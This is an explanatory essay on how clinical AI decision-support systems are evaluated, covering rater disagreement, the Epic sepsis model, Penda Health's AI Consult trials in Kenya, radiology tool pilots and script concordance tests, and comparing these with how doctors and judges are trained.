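Bad corrections may explain only part of the increase in new problems. A language model drafted the corrections, and the raters considered only 72% of them clinically valid. The physicians also confirmed the original error in only 84 of the 150 cases, so some corrections may have been unnecessary. But the raters thought only 9% of the corrections introduced a risk of their own, and the increase in new problems was about the same, 11 points, in the 84 cases with confirmed errors.

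Chen and colleagues propose that a doctor's correction can go out of date. Suppose an AI system fails to recommend a blood thinner, and a doctor correctly tells it to recommend one. The next day a scan shows bleeding, which makes the drug dangerous, but the system keeps recommending it because it is still following the correction.

There is some evidence for this. Claims that the current results didn't support made up 21% of the new unsafe problems after a structured correction, compared with 13% after a rejection. That is roughly 6 in every 100 corrected trajectories and 3 in every 100 rejected ones. The difference before rounding is nearly 4 points, so these claims account for perhaps a third of the 10.5-point increase. A system may also follow an outdated correction without making a false claim, for example by failing to order a new test. Measuring this would require tracing each unsafe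 recommendation back to its source, which the researchers suggest as a next step.

In the meantime, a doctor who corrects a system on Monday should check the correction again when Tuesday's results arrive.

### Clinicians disagree about harm

The raters agreed reasonably well on whether a final diagnosis was acceptable (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63), but much less on potential harm (0.23).

Agreement was even lower in a separate pilot in which all ten raters judged the same 50 errors. Their kappa was 0.16 on whether the decision carried moderate or severe potential harm, and 0.04, barely better than chance, on whether it was clinically unacceptable.

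Taking the median of three ratings and sending the widest disagreements to a senior physician both help, but another panel could still have produced a very different figure from 55.2%. The confidence interval of 43% to 67% accounts for chance in the sampling of trajectories, but not for the choice of raters. The three senior physicians also co-wrote the paper, though they didn't know which system had made each decision.

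Rating errors accumulate across a trajectory, just as unsafe decisions do. If a panel wrongly flags 10% of safe decisions, a flawless system that makes four decisions per case will appear to have made an unsafe one in 34% of its trajectories. A panel that misses unsafe decisions makes a system look safer than it is, so the published figures could be too high or too low.

The ratings also describe potential harm rather than actual injuries. Doctors had already treated the hospital patients, and no system's recommendation affected their care. A rating of "severe" means that following the recommendation could foreseeably have caused harm, but a competent doctor might not have followed it. Chen and colleagues warn against reading the figures as rates of patient harm.

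Two other limits make it hard to judge AI from these results. The audit didn't put doctors' decisions through the same process, so it can't show whether the systems were more or less dangerous than ordinary care. Also, as in the MIRA study, the systems got no answer to a sensible request if the original doctors had never made it.

### The Epic sepsis model

A replay also can't show how a system will perform in another hospital. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) reports that a test at a large academic hospital found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and produced alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

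Suppose 70 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. The model flags 180 patients, including only about 23 of the 70, so roughly seven out of eight alerts are false alarms. A nurse could reasonably start to ignore the alerts, but would then also ignore those for the 23 patients who do develop sepsis.

A model may fail to transfer because hospitals can mean different things by the same label. Abdelqader and colleagues note that developers can define sepsis by billing codes, formal surveillance criteria, doctors' notes or the treatment given, and each definition produces a different model.

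The Epic model is an older prediction system, so its failure is weak evidence of how accurate a current language model would be. It is still a good reason to test a system locally before relying on it, which researchers often don't do. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) examined how 20 studies had evaluated their systems. Only eight had tested them live or on new patients as they arrived, and seven had relied entirely on past records.

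### The Penda Health study

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, tested a tool called AI Consult in early 2025 by giving it to some clinicians and not others. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi.

Clinical officers, who have less training than doctors, provide most of the care. As an officer fills in a patient's record, AI Consult sends it to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The model returns one of three colours. Green means no concerns, and yellow offers optional advice. Red shows a warning that the officer must read before continuing, but the officer still makes the decision.

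Penda randomly gave about half of the officers in each clinic access to the tool. For the others, it ran the tool in the background without showing them anything, so the researchers could see what alerts those officers would have received.

The researchers then asked 108 doctors to rate the records of 5,666 visits. These doctors didn't know which officers had the tool, or that the study was about one. In the main study period, from March to mid-April, officers with AI Consult made fewer errors of every kind:

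| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits needed to prevent one error |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10.3% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 13.9 |

These figures imply that the tool lowered the diagnostic error rate from about 35% to 29% and the treatment error rate from about 57% to 49%. The improvement is worthwhile, but many errors remain.

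There are several reasons for caution. When two doctors rated the same visit, their agreement on whether there was an error was low, with a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29 depending on the type of error. They also rated only the written record. AI Consult encouraged officers to write longer notes, so some visits may have looked better only because the officer wrote down more. This would affect the history scores most. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the doctors and took part in the analysis.

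Patients didn't report a clear benefit. Eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and only about 38% of patients answered the follow-up call.

#### Getting officers to use the advice

At first, officers who could see the tool's warnings finished 35% to 40% of their visits with a red alert unresolved, about the same as those who couldn't see them. Penda made the tool faster and more reliable, recruited colleagues to coach the officers, and showed each officer how they compared with others. The share of visits with an unresolved alert then fell to 20% among officers who could see the warnings, while it stayed at about 40% in the other group.

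The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 12.7% in the main period. The underlying model was GPT-4o throughout, so testing the model on stored cases would have missed most of what changed.

Unseen or ignored alerts can lead to serious harm. Early in the study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The researchers couldn't establish whether the officer had seen the alerts.

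#### Fewer errors before any alert

The officers also seem to have learned from the tool. Korom and colleagues looked at the first response in each visit, before the officer had received any advice about that patient. In the AI group, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. In the other group it stayed between 45% and 50%.

One explanation is that the officers had only learned to write notes that avoided alerts. Recording missing vital signs, for instance, would remove a red alert. But first alerts about treatment also fell, by 10 to 15 percentage points, which is harder to explain by better paperwork. The alerts were also related to the quality of care, at least in the judgement of the doctors, who found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red alert for diagnosis and in 21% of those that ended with a green one.

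The study didn't take the tool away afterwards, so it can't show how much the officers would have remembered without it.

### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

A second Penda trial, which began four days after the first study ended, tested whether patients did better with AI Consult. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

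Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

The two groups had different mixes of clinics, which may explain why the raw figures slightly favour the control group while the adjusted ones favour the tool. A single clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. If clinics with a larger share of the AI group had sicker patients, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

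The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The model cost about four US cents per patient to run, so reducing failures from 2.0% to 1.6% would be worth the expense. Detecting that reduction reliably would take roughly 17,000 patients in each group, and more after accounting for each officer treating many patients.

The difference may also have been small because some officers in the control group had used AI Consult in the first study and kept the habits they learned, which would have made the two groups more alike.

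As in the first study, the notes improved. Reviewers were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. But the tool had no clear effect on correct antibiotic use or the treatment of high blood pressure, and officers who used it identified slightly fewer people at risk of diabetes. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool was safe and that any benefit to patients is probably modest.

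The tool can matter a great deal to a few patients without this being visible in that average. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who credits AI Consult with helping her detect signs of a heart defect in an infant. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Cases like this may be too rare to change the overall failure rate, but one story isn't enough to establish how often they happen.

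#### Good advice that officers didn't follow

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

Officers fully followed the advice in 19.5% of these cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel considered their choice justified only 28.4% of the time. Officers who ignored the advice made at most 232 of the 716 unjustified choices. At least 484 came from officers who had followed some or all of the advice, so partial compliance was often not enough.

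### When the advice is wrong

Clinicians can also follow advice that they should reject. Chen and colleagues cite *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a study of an AI system in African primary care. In that study, 67 of 115 actively harmful recommendations (58%) reached the final clinical record despite the officers' review.

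Experience and training in AI do not fully protect physicians from incorrect AI advice. Abdelqader and colleagues describe an experiment in which incorrect AI suggestions swayed radiologists at every level of experience when they read mammograms, though the least experienced were the most vulnerable. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that physicians with training in AI are still susceptible to bad advice.

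Whether a system helps overall depends on both kinds of mistake. Let *p* be the share of cases in which its advice is right, *g* the improvement in the clinician's accuracy when it is right, and *l* the loss when it is wrong. Then

change in accuracy = *p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*.

Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time without help, 80% of the time with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. Correct advice raises accuracy by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 20. If the advice is right in 91% of cases, the doctor's overall accuracy rises by 7.3 points. The advice lowers overall accuracy only if it is right less than two-thirds of the time.

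Researchers who want to measure the loss precisely need plenty of wrong advice, so they may plant errors in half of the cases. With the figures above, the doctor's accuracy would fall by 5 points in such an experiment, even though the same system would help in practice. The results help estimate *l*, but anyone deciding whether to use the system also needs to know how often it is wrong with real patients and how serious those errors are.

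Abdelqader and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which physicians with access to a language model diagnosed cases no better than those using conventional resources, although the model alone did better than either group. In another study, however, a research system called AMIE helped clinicians produce better lists of possible diagnoses. The difference may partly come from how people work with the system, since Chen and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a structured way of working with AI improved diagnosis.

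## How the training of human decision-makers differs

Clinicians and judges who use a decision-support system have to notice when its advice is wrong. Most of them learned to decide cases without such a system, and their training relied on supervision and conversation far more than on scoring their answers against labels.

### How professionals learn to decide

Many teaching doctors follow a short routine that Jon Neher and colleagues published in 1992. After a trainee examines a patient and reports back, the senior doctor asks her to commit to a diagnosis and give the evidence for it, then teaches a general rule, tells her what she did well and corrects her mistakes.

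Asking trainees for their evidence is useful even when their diagnosis is right. A trainee who suspects a heart attack because the patient's pain spreads to his jaw will probably recognise the next one too. If she suspects it only because her last patient had one, she was right by luck, and a test that scored only her answer would not reveal that.

She also has to find the information she needs. The man may not mention that he stopped taking his blood thinner last week unless she asks. Medical schools test this skill with actors who play patients and reveal some facts only when asked the right question. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* notes that such exams take a lot of staff and organisation. Computer-based virtual patients are cheaper, but most give students little individual feedback on their case summaries, according to Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues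 (2026) in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*.

Trainees earn responsibility one task at a time. Olle ten Cate, a Dutch specialist in medical education, proposed in 2005 that supervisors decide separately for each task how far to trust a trainee. The usual scale has five levels: watching, doing the task with a supervisor in the room, doing it with a supervisor nearby, doing it alone, and supervising others. The same trainee may treat pneumonia alone but insert a chest drain only with a supervisor in the room.

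Hospitals also hold regular meetings about deaths and complications, where doctors reconstruct a case and look for the decision that went wrong. They may find that nobody passed on a test result, which more practice at diagnosis would not fix.

In the United States, most judges have worked as lawyers, but few have decided cases under supervision before they start deciding alone. An appeal court may correct a judge's legal mistake, but it can't tell her whether the people she detained would have reoffended if released.

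### The same steps for a system

| Part of the training | What a trainee gets | What a system usually gets |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised cases | Hundreds or thousands, some with a supervisor watching | Thousands or millions of stored cases with answers |
| Questions about reasons | Has to defend an answer and hears why it was wrong | The correct answer, usually without a reason |
| Missing information | Has to ask for it | A fixed record |
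| Responsibility | Grows task by task | May go from stored cases to every patient in a hospital at once |
| Review of errors | A discussion of what led to the mistake | A higher error rate, and perhaps a new training example |

A supervisor's reasons can teach a trainee what labelled cases leave unclear. Suppose a drug needs a lower dose in patients with poor kidney function, and most such patients are also over 70. In a training set of 100 patients, 95 have both features or neither, so only the other 5 can show which feature matters. A supervisor who says "because of her kidneys" can settle the question with one patient. But if the supervisor names the wrong feature, the trainee learns a wrong rule just as fast, whereas the 5 informative patients might have taught the right one.

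Other differences are only in how trainees and AI systems are tested. Examiners watch a trainee question a patient, while developers usually score only a system's final answer, which leaves untested whether the system can ask good questions. Similarly, a trainee can give her supervisors excellent reasons for her decisions and still be less accurate than her colleagues, and supervisors who don't count her errors may never find out.

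Hospitals trust people on much less statistical evidence than they should accept for an AI system. If a supervisor watches a trainee perform a procedure 20 times without a mistake, the trainee's true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, with 95% confidence. Relying on 20 observations is reasonable partly because a trainee who can do the procedure will often notice when the 21st patient is unusual and call for help. An AI system may give no sign that a case is unlike its training cases, so its developers need to test it on many more cases, including unusual ones.

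### The hospital study of five AI tools

In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf describe what happened when experienced radiologists judged AI tools by both standards. From January to November 2019, they observed the radiology department of a large American hospital, which they call Urbanside. They sat in on 31 meetings about AI tools, did 22 interviews and studied 23 managers, most of whom still read scans.

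The managers chose five tools with impressive published results and tried them on the hospital's own cases:

| Tool | What it did | Published score | Reference answers in the hospital's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour | Outlined three regions of a tumour on MRI scans | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 | One senior specialist |
| Bone age | Estimated a child's skeletal age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of two specialists |
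| Mammogram | Marked areas as malignant or benign | 0.93 | One specialist |
| Chest triage | Sorted X-rays so that urgent ones came first | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for another | Agreed answer of two specialists |
| Breast ultrasound | Classified a lesion that a doctor had marked | 0.88 | Biopsy or three-month follow-up for some cases, one specialist for most |

Most of the scores are AUCs. The brain tumour scores measure how closely the tool's outlines matched an expert's, and the bone age score measures agreement with experts to within 12 months. According to their developers, the mammogram tool beat radiologists by 0.11 and the ultrasound tool beat them by about 0.05.

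All five tools disappointed the managers. On seeing the brain tumour results, one manager said, "The segmentation is atrocious! It takes half the scalp with it." The bone age tool often disagreed with the local specialists, and the managers wondered whether its developers had used a different standard. Doctors estimate bone age by comparing an X-ray with a medical atlas, of which there is more than one.

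Lebovitz and colleagues report the managers' reactions to the pilots but no accuracy figures, so it is hard to tell how badly each tool did. In a later MIT Sloan Management Review article, they write that "several" of the tools did extremely poorly, which is a weaker claim than saying all five fell short.

#### Why the pilots are hard to interpret

The pilots used less reliable reference answers than some of the original tests. The ultrasound tool's developers had used biopsies or a diagnosis after a year of follow-up, while the hospital mostly used one radiologist's opinion. Lebovitz and colleagues cite research that found diagnostic errors in 10% to 20% of cases. If the radiologist was wrong 15% of the time, and the errors were independent of the tool's, a tool that was right 95% of the time would appear to be right only 81.5% of the time. Errors in the reference answers would not explain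 an outline that includes the scalp, however.

The managers came to see this problem themselves. "Is the radiologist right? We don't know!" one of them said. When they displayed one of their own tumour outlines, they disagreed about how to draw it and found that several accepted methods gave different outlines.

The mammogram tool's developers compared it with radiologists who judged a single mammogram without seeing earlier images, so that both had the same information. Radiologists normally compare a scan with the patient's previous ones, and failing to do so counts as malpractice in this field.

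The two accounts of the study differ on how the missing images affected the result. In the original paper, the labels for this tool came from biopsies, so the missing images would have made the radiologists look worse without affecting the correct answers. The magazine article describes a breast cancer tool, apparently the same one, whose labels came from a panel looking at single mammograms. If the article is right, the labels themselves were poor, which is a more serious fault.

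#### Three tools still went forward

Despite the pilots, the managers kept exploring the brain tumour, bone age and chest triage tools. They thought their existing way of measuring brain tumours was so bad that almost any alternative looked better. The chest tool only changed the order in which radiologists read X-rays, so a false alarm did little harm as long as the tool didn't push urgent cases down the queue. The managers changed its label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal" because they didn't want those patients moved up.

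The managers were less sure about the two breast tools. Each could cause a missed cancer or an unnecessary biopsy, and the ultrasound tool required doctors to draw two boxes around every lesion, which slowed them down. The managers couldn't establish that either tool had a benefit to set against these risks.

These decisions seem more sensible than choosing the tools with the highest AUC. The mammogram tool scored higher than the chest tool did in one of its categories, but a mistake by the chest tool mattered much less.

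### Know-what and know-how

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the episode by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. Know-what is the recorded answer, such as "malignant". Know-how is the set of practices that produce a good answer, many of which experts find hard to put into words. A radiologist's know-how includes comparing old scans, asking for an ultrasound, ringing a colleague and recognising when an image is too poor to use.

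Developers had trained and tested the tools on know-what alone. Radiologists judge each other largely by know-how, partly because they often never learn whether a diagnosis was right. A radiologist sued for missing a disease can defend herself by showing that she followed accepted practice.

Lebovitz and colleagues recommend that human experts make the final decision where knowledge is very uncertain. Elsewhere, they want developers to train and test tools on measures closer to know-how. They also worry that if doctors rely on a tool's answers, the profession will stop improving the practices that produced those answers. But in the Penda study, clinical officers began to write better first drafts after working with AI Consult, which suggests that using a tool can also improve practice.

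A weakness of the recommendation about know-how is that good practice doesn't guarantee good results. Comparing a mammogram with earlier ones is surely a good idea, but researchers need biopsies and later outcomes to show that it finds more cancers. A profession that judged its members only by whether they followed accepted practice could keep a useless practice for decades. Developers can use know-how to decide what information a system should have, but they need verified answers to find out whether the system uses that information well.

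### What still applies to language models

The five tools were image classifiers from 2019. Each took a fixed set of images and returned a category, a number or an outline. None of them could request last year's mammogram or use a radiologist's reason for disagreeing. American rules at the time also required the approved version to stay unchanged, so any improvement needed a new approval.

The findings about labels apply to any system. A language model's score is only as reliable as the answers used to mark it. A hospital also still has to test the model on its own patients.

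The complaint that a tool has too little information about the case is weaker now, because a language model can read a patient's history and earlier reports and suggest what to find out next. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, clinicians judged the model's choice of diagnostic test exactly right in 87.5% of cases and unhelpful in 1.5%, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The model received full marks for its written reasoning in 78 of 80 cases, and did better than both senior and trainee doctors.

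Language models can now pass tests of some things that Lebovitz and colleagues found missing in 2019. But these tests rely on written information, and Joseph Alderman, an anaesthetist and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, told the Science Media Centre that diagnosing and planning treatment from such information is a small part of most doctors' work.

Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a study that found much the same pattern as ClinTraj. The 21 language models tested were increasingly good at naming the diagnosis from full information, but poor at listing possible diagnoses when information was missing. Models built to reason at length did better, although *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks* calls the improvement incremental. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the pattern is more informative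 than the scores.

Language models can also use a reason, and in ClinTraj a full correction resolved far more errors than a bare rejection. But the effect usually ends with the conversation. If a senior doctor tells a trainee why a drug is dangerous for a patient with poor kidney function, the trainee can apply this to later patients. A language model will do so only if someone adds the reason to its instructions, stores it where the model can retrieve it, or retrains the model.

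### How much professionals learn from experience

So far the comparison has assumed that professional training works. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when it does. They came from opposite sides of the question, since Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement and Klein had studied firefighters who made good decisions in seconds. They agreed that two conditions are necessary for skilled intuition:

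1. The environment is regular enough for the available clues to predict what will happen.
2. People have enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn what the clues mean.

Chess meets both conditions. In his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman later contrasted anaesthetists, who soon see the effect of what they do, with radiologists, who hear little about the accuracy of their diagnoses or the diseases they miss. Kahneman and Klein also cite a review by James Shanteau that found good performance among livestock judges and test pilots, and poor performance among court judges and clinical psychologists.

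Selective labels also limit what a bail judge learns from experience, because she may hear about people she released who then committed a crime but not about those she wrongly detained. Over twenty years, this could make her too strict and more confident in her judgement. Kahneman and Klein warn that people's confidence in their intuitions is a poor guide to whether they are right.

#### Formulas against clinical judgement

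In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those from simple statistical formulas and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies on subjects from medical diagnosis to criminal behaviour. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and the clinician in 6% to 16%. In the rest they were about equally good.

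One advantage of a formula is that it always gives the same answer to the same case. Suppose a clinician applies a sound rule, but tiredness and mood add some random variation to her judgements. Let *r* be the correlation between the rule's predictions and the outcomes, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. Then

correlation of her judgements with the outcomes = *r* × √(share of the variation in her judgements that comes from the rule).

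If *r* is 0.50 and the rule accounts for 64% of the variation, her correlation is 0.50 × 0.8, or 0.40. A formula that copied her rule without the random part would reach 0.50.

In 1970 Lewis Goldberg fitted formulas to the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists, and most of the formulas were slightly more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. A system trained on an expert's answers can therefore do better than the expert by leaving out the expert's random mistakes, though it will still copy the systematic ones. Developers need verified answers to detect either the improvement or the copied mistakes.

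Meehl also described a case where a person should overrule the formula. A formula might predict that a professor will go to the cinema on Tuesday because he nearly always does, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. However, people tend to see such exceptions too often, and overrule the formula for reasons that turn out not to matter.

These studies are good evidence against assuming that an experienced professional must be more accurate than a simple tool. But researchers can compare accuracy only when they have recorded outcomes, so there is little evidence about decisions where nobody agrees on what a good outcome is. The judge in the Dane County trial also made fewer unnecessary demands for cash bail than following the PSA alone would have produced. And unlike a formula in Meehl's sense, a language model can give two answers to the same case,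 so it may lose the advantage of consistency.

### Labelled cases for people: the PERFORMS scheme

Labelled cases can give feedback to professionals who otherwise lack it. British breast screening has used them to test and train mammogram readers since 1991 through PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening). Each reader judges sets of 60 difficult cases whose answers are known, then sees which ones they got wrong and how their results compare with those of anonymous colleagues.

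These readers learn slowly from ordinary work because cancer is rare. If 8 in 1,000 women at screening have cancer, a reader who examines images from 5,000 women a year will encounter about 40 cancers. The reader may not hear about a missed cancer until the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening, normally three years later.

The scheme also lets researchers test an AI system on the same cases as many people. In 2023 Yan Chen and colleagues ran a commercial AI program on two PERFORMS sets that 552 readers had already judged. The sets contained 70 breasts with cancer, more than the reader in the example would see in a year.

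The program had an AUC of 0.93 and the readers averaged 0.88, a difference that chance could explain. At the developer's recommended threshold, the program had a sensitivity of 84% and the readers 90%. That gap is about 4 of the 70 cancers and wasn't statistically significant either. The program's specificity was higher, at 89% compared with 76%.

With 552 readers, a few unusually good or bad experts have little effect on the comparison. But it doesn't show how the readers perform at work, where cancers are much rarer and they aren't taking a test.

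PERFORMS supplements supervised training, and other people had already taught its readers to interpret mammograms. A developer who has only the labelled cases therefore gives the system only part of the training a reader gets. But hospitals that never test their experts on such cases also leave out part of that training.

### Script concordance tests

PERFORMS works because biopsies and follow-up can establish whether a woman had cancer. Many clinical questions have several defensible answers, as *Learning-by-Concordance Approach in Health Professions Education* points out. Medical schools have developed the script concordance test for such questions. Test-takers judge how a new piece of information should change a doctor's opinion, and they get credit for answers that experts gave.

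A question might describe a woman with sudden breathlessness and ask the student to consider a blood clot in the lung. It then adds that she took a long flight last week. The student chooses a number from −2 (a clot is now much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). Under the usual scoring rule,

credit = number of panel members who gave that answer / number who gave the most popular answer.

Here is an invented panel of ten:

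| Answer | Panel members | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 3 | 0.50 |
| +1 | 6 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.17 |
| −1 or −2 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary answer key would accept only +1 and mark four of the ten experts wrong. With partial credit, someone who answers like a randomly chosen panel member gets 77% on this question. A score of 77% therefore doesn't mean a 23% error rate, and researchers have to compare a system's score with doctors' scores.

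With this method, the panel members may all make the same mistake, as with any expert labels. Matthew Lineberry and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that students can also gain marks by avoiding the ends of the scale, because panels choose +2 and −2 less often. A cautious student could then outscore a more decisive one who reasons just as well.

#### Results for language models

McCoy and colleagues tested ten language models on 750 of these questions from ten collections. According to PcMed Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. The models matched or beat medical students on several tests but didn't reach the level of senior trainees or fully qualified doctors.

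The models chose extreme answers too often, and often changed their opinion when the new information should have made no difference. Both are faults in a system that advises doctors. But given how the scoring treats extreme answers, part of the gap may come from how the models use the scale. Qualified doctors may also have an advantage because they had the same training as the panel.

Models designed to reason step by step weren't consistently better. In an earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, o1-preview scored 58.5% and GPT-4o 63.6%, although o1-preview usually does better on medical exams. Step-by-step reasoning itself probably isn't the problem, because o3, a later reasoning model, did well. All these models are now old.

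In *ER-Reason*, Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025) adapted the test to a sequence of decisions. They used 194 emergency cases from a large American hospital and revealed the evidence to a model in steps. At each step, the model assessed how the new finding changed the likelihood of a diagnosis, then ranked all the possible diagnoses. Two emergency doctors had independently answered the same questions, and a third settled their disagreements.

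The two doctors gave exactly the same answer only 52.6% of the time. A single agreed answer hides much of this disagreement, so a large panel with partial credit would have been fairer. Mehandru and colleagues used three doctors because specialists were scarce and the work took a long time.

The most interesting part of the study gave the models a doctor's explanation of what each finding meant. The table shows how often the models then ranked the right diagnosis first at the end of the case:

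| Model | No explanations | Explanation of the current finding | Explanations of all findings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.1% | 85.6% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.6% | 82.5% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.4% | 79.9% | 85.1% |

All eight models improved a great deal, much as a trainee might with a supervisor's help, though some of the explanations nearly gave away the answer. One described a particular diagnosis as the least likely because it did not fit the symptoms. Mehandru and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may have helped partly by directing attention to the most relevant diagnosis. A better test of learning would be to explain one patient's findings to a model and then see whether it does better on a similar patient without help.

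Mehandru and colleagues suggest that the models may struggle more with updating their opinions than with medical knowledge. But seven of the eight models did worse when they received all the evidence at once and simply picked a diagnosis than when they worked through the case in steps without explanations. If updating were the main difficulty, we would expect the opposite.

Disagreement among experts also matters for treatment. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* compared language models with an international panel on disputed questions about early breast cancer. The models' first choice matched the panel's 54% to 64% of the time. On questions with more than two options, the figure rose to 77% to 89% when either of the top two choices counted. If a panel splits 55 to 45, a model that gives the minority answer isn't clearly wrong, and a developer who trains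 it to give the majority answer would be hiding a real disagreement.

### Training people to use AI without a correct answer

People also need training in how to use a system's advice. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of people learning to diagnose cancer, the researchers expected AI to help most when learners had it both during training and afterwards. They reasoned that AI predictions during training give learners a first idea of how to recognise the disease, which then helps them judge the AI's advice on later cases. A biopsy can show whether a learner was right to accept that advice.

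Child welfare often has no such check. Allegheny County's system predicts only removal from home, so a hotline worker who overrules a low score may be right even if the child stays at home. Scoring her against the system's label would train her to predict removals.

Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023), in *Training Towards Critical Use*, propose that training for such cases should aim instead for "critical use", which means comparing the system's prediction with what the person knows that isn't available to the system. They ran a randomised online experiment in which people with no experience of child welfare got quick practice at screening maltreatment reports with AI advice, and their mistakes harmed nobody.

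After practising, the novices disagreed with the AI in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. Their written explanations cited details from the family descriptions, which the AI model hadn't received. They had apparently learned something about when the system's advice was incomplete.

It is less clear that the novices made better decisions. Experienced workers are a reasonable model for a beginner, but they also get poor feedback and may share a bias. Teaching novices to disagree with the AI as experienced workers do would pass on any shared bias. The same uncertainty affects education more widely. *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026) describes how students judge whether AI-generated material suits their purpose, but leaves how to assess this skill to future research.

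Trainers can still check part of a worker's reasoning. If she overrules a low score because a neighbour reported that a child was alone at night, they can look up whether the neighbour said so and whether the system had that information. They can also give her the same case without the neighbour's report. If she still overrules the score, the report wasn't her real reason.
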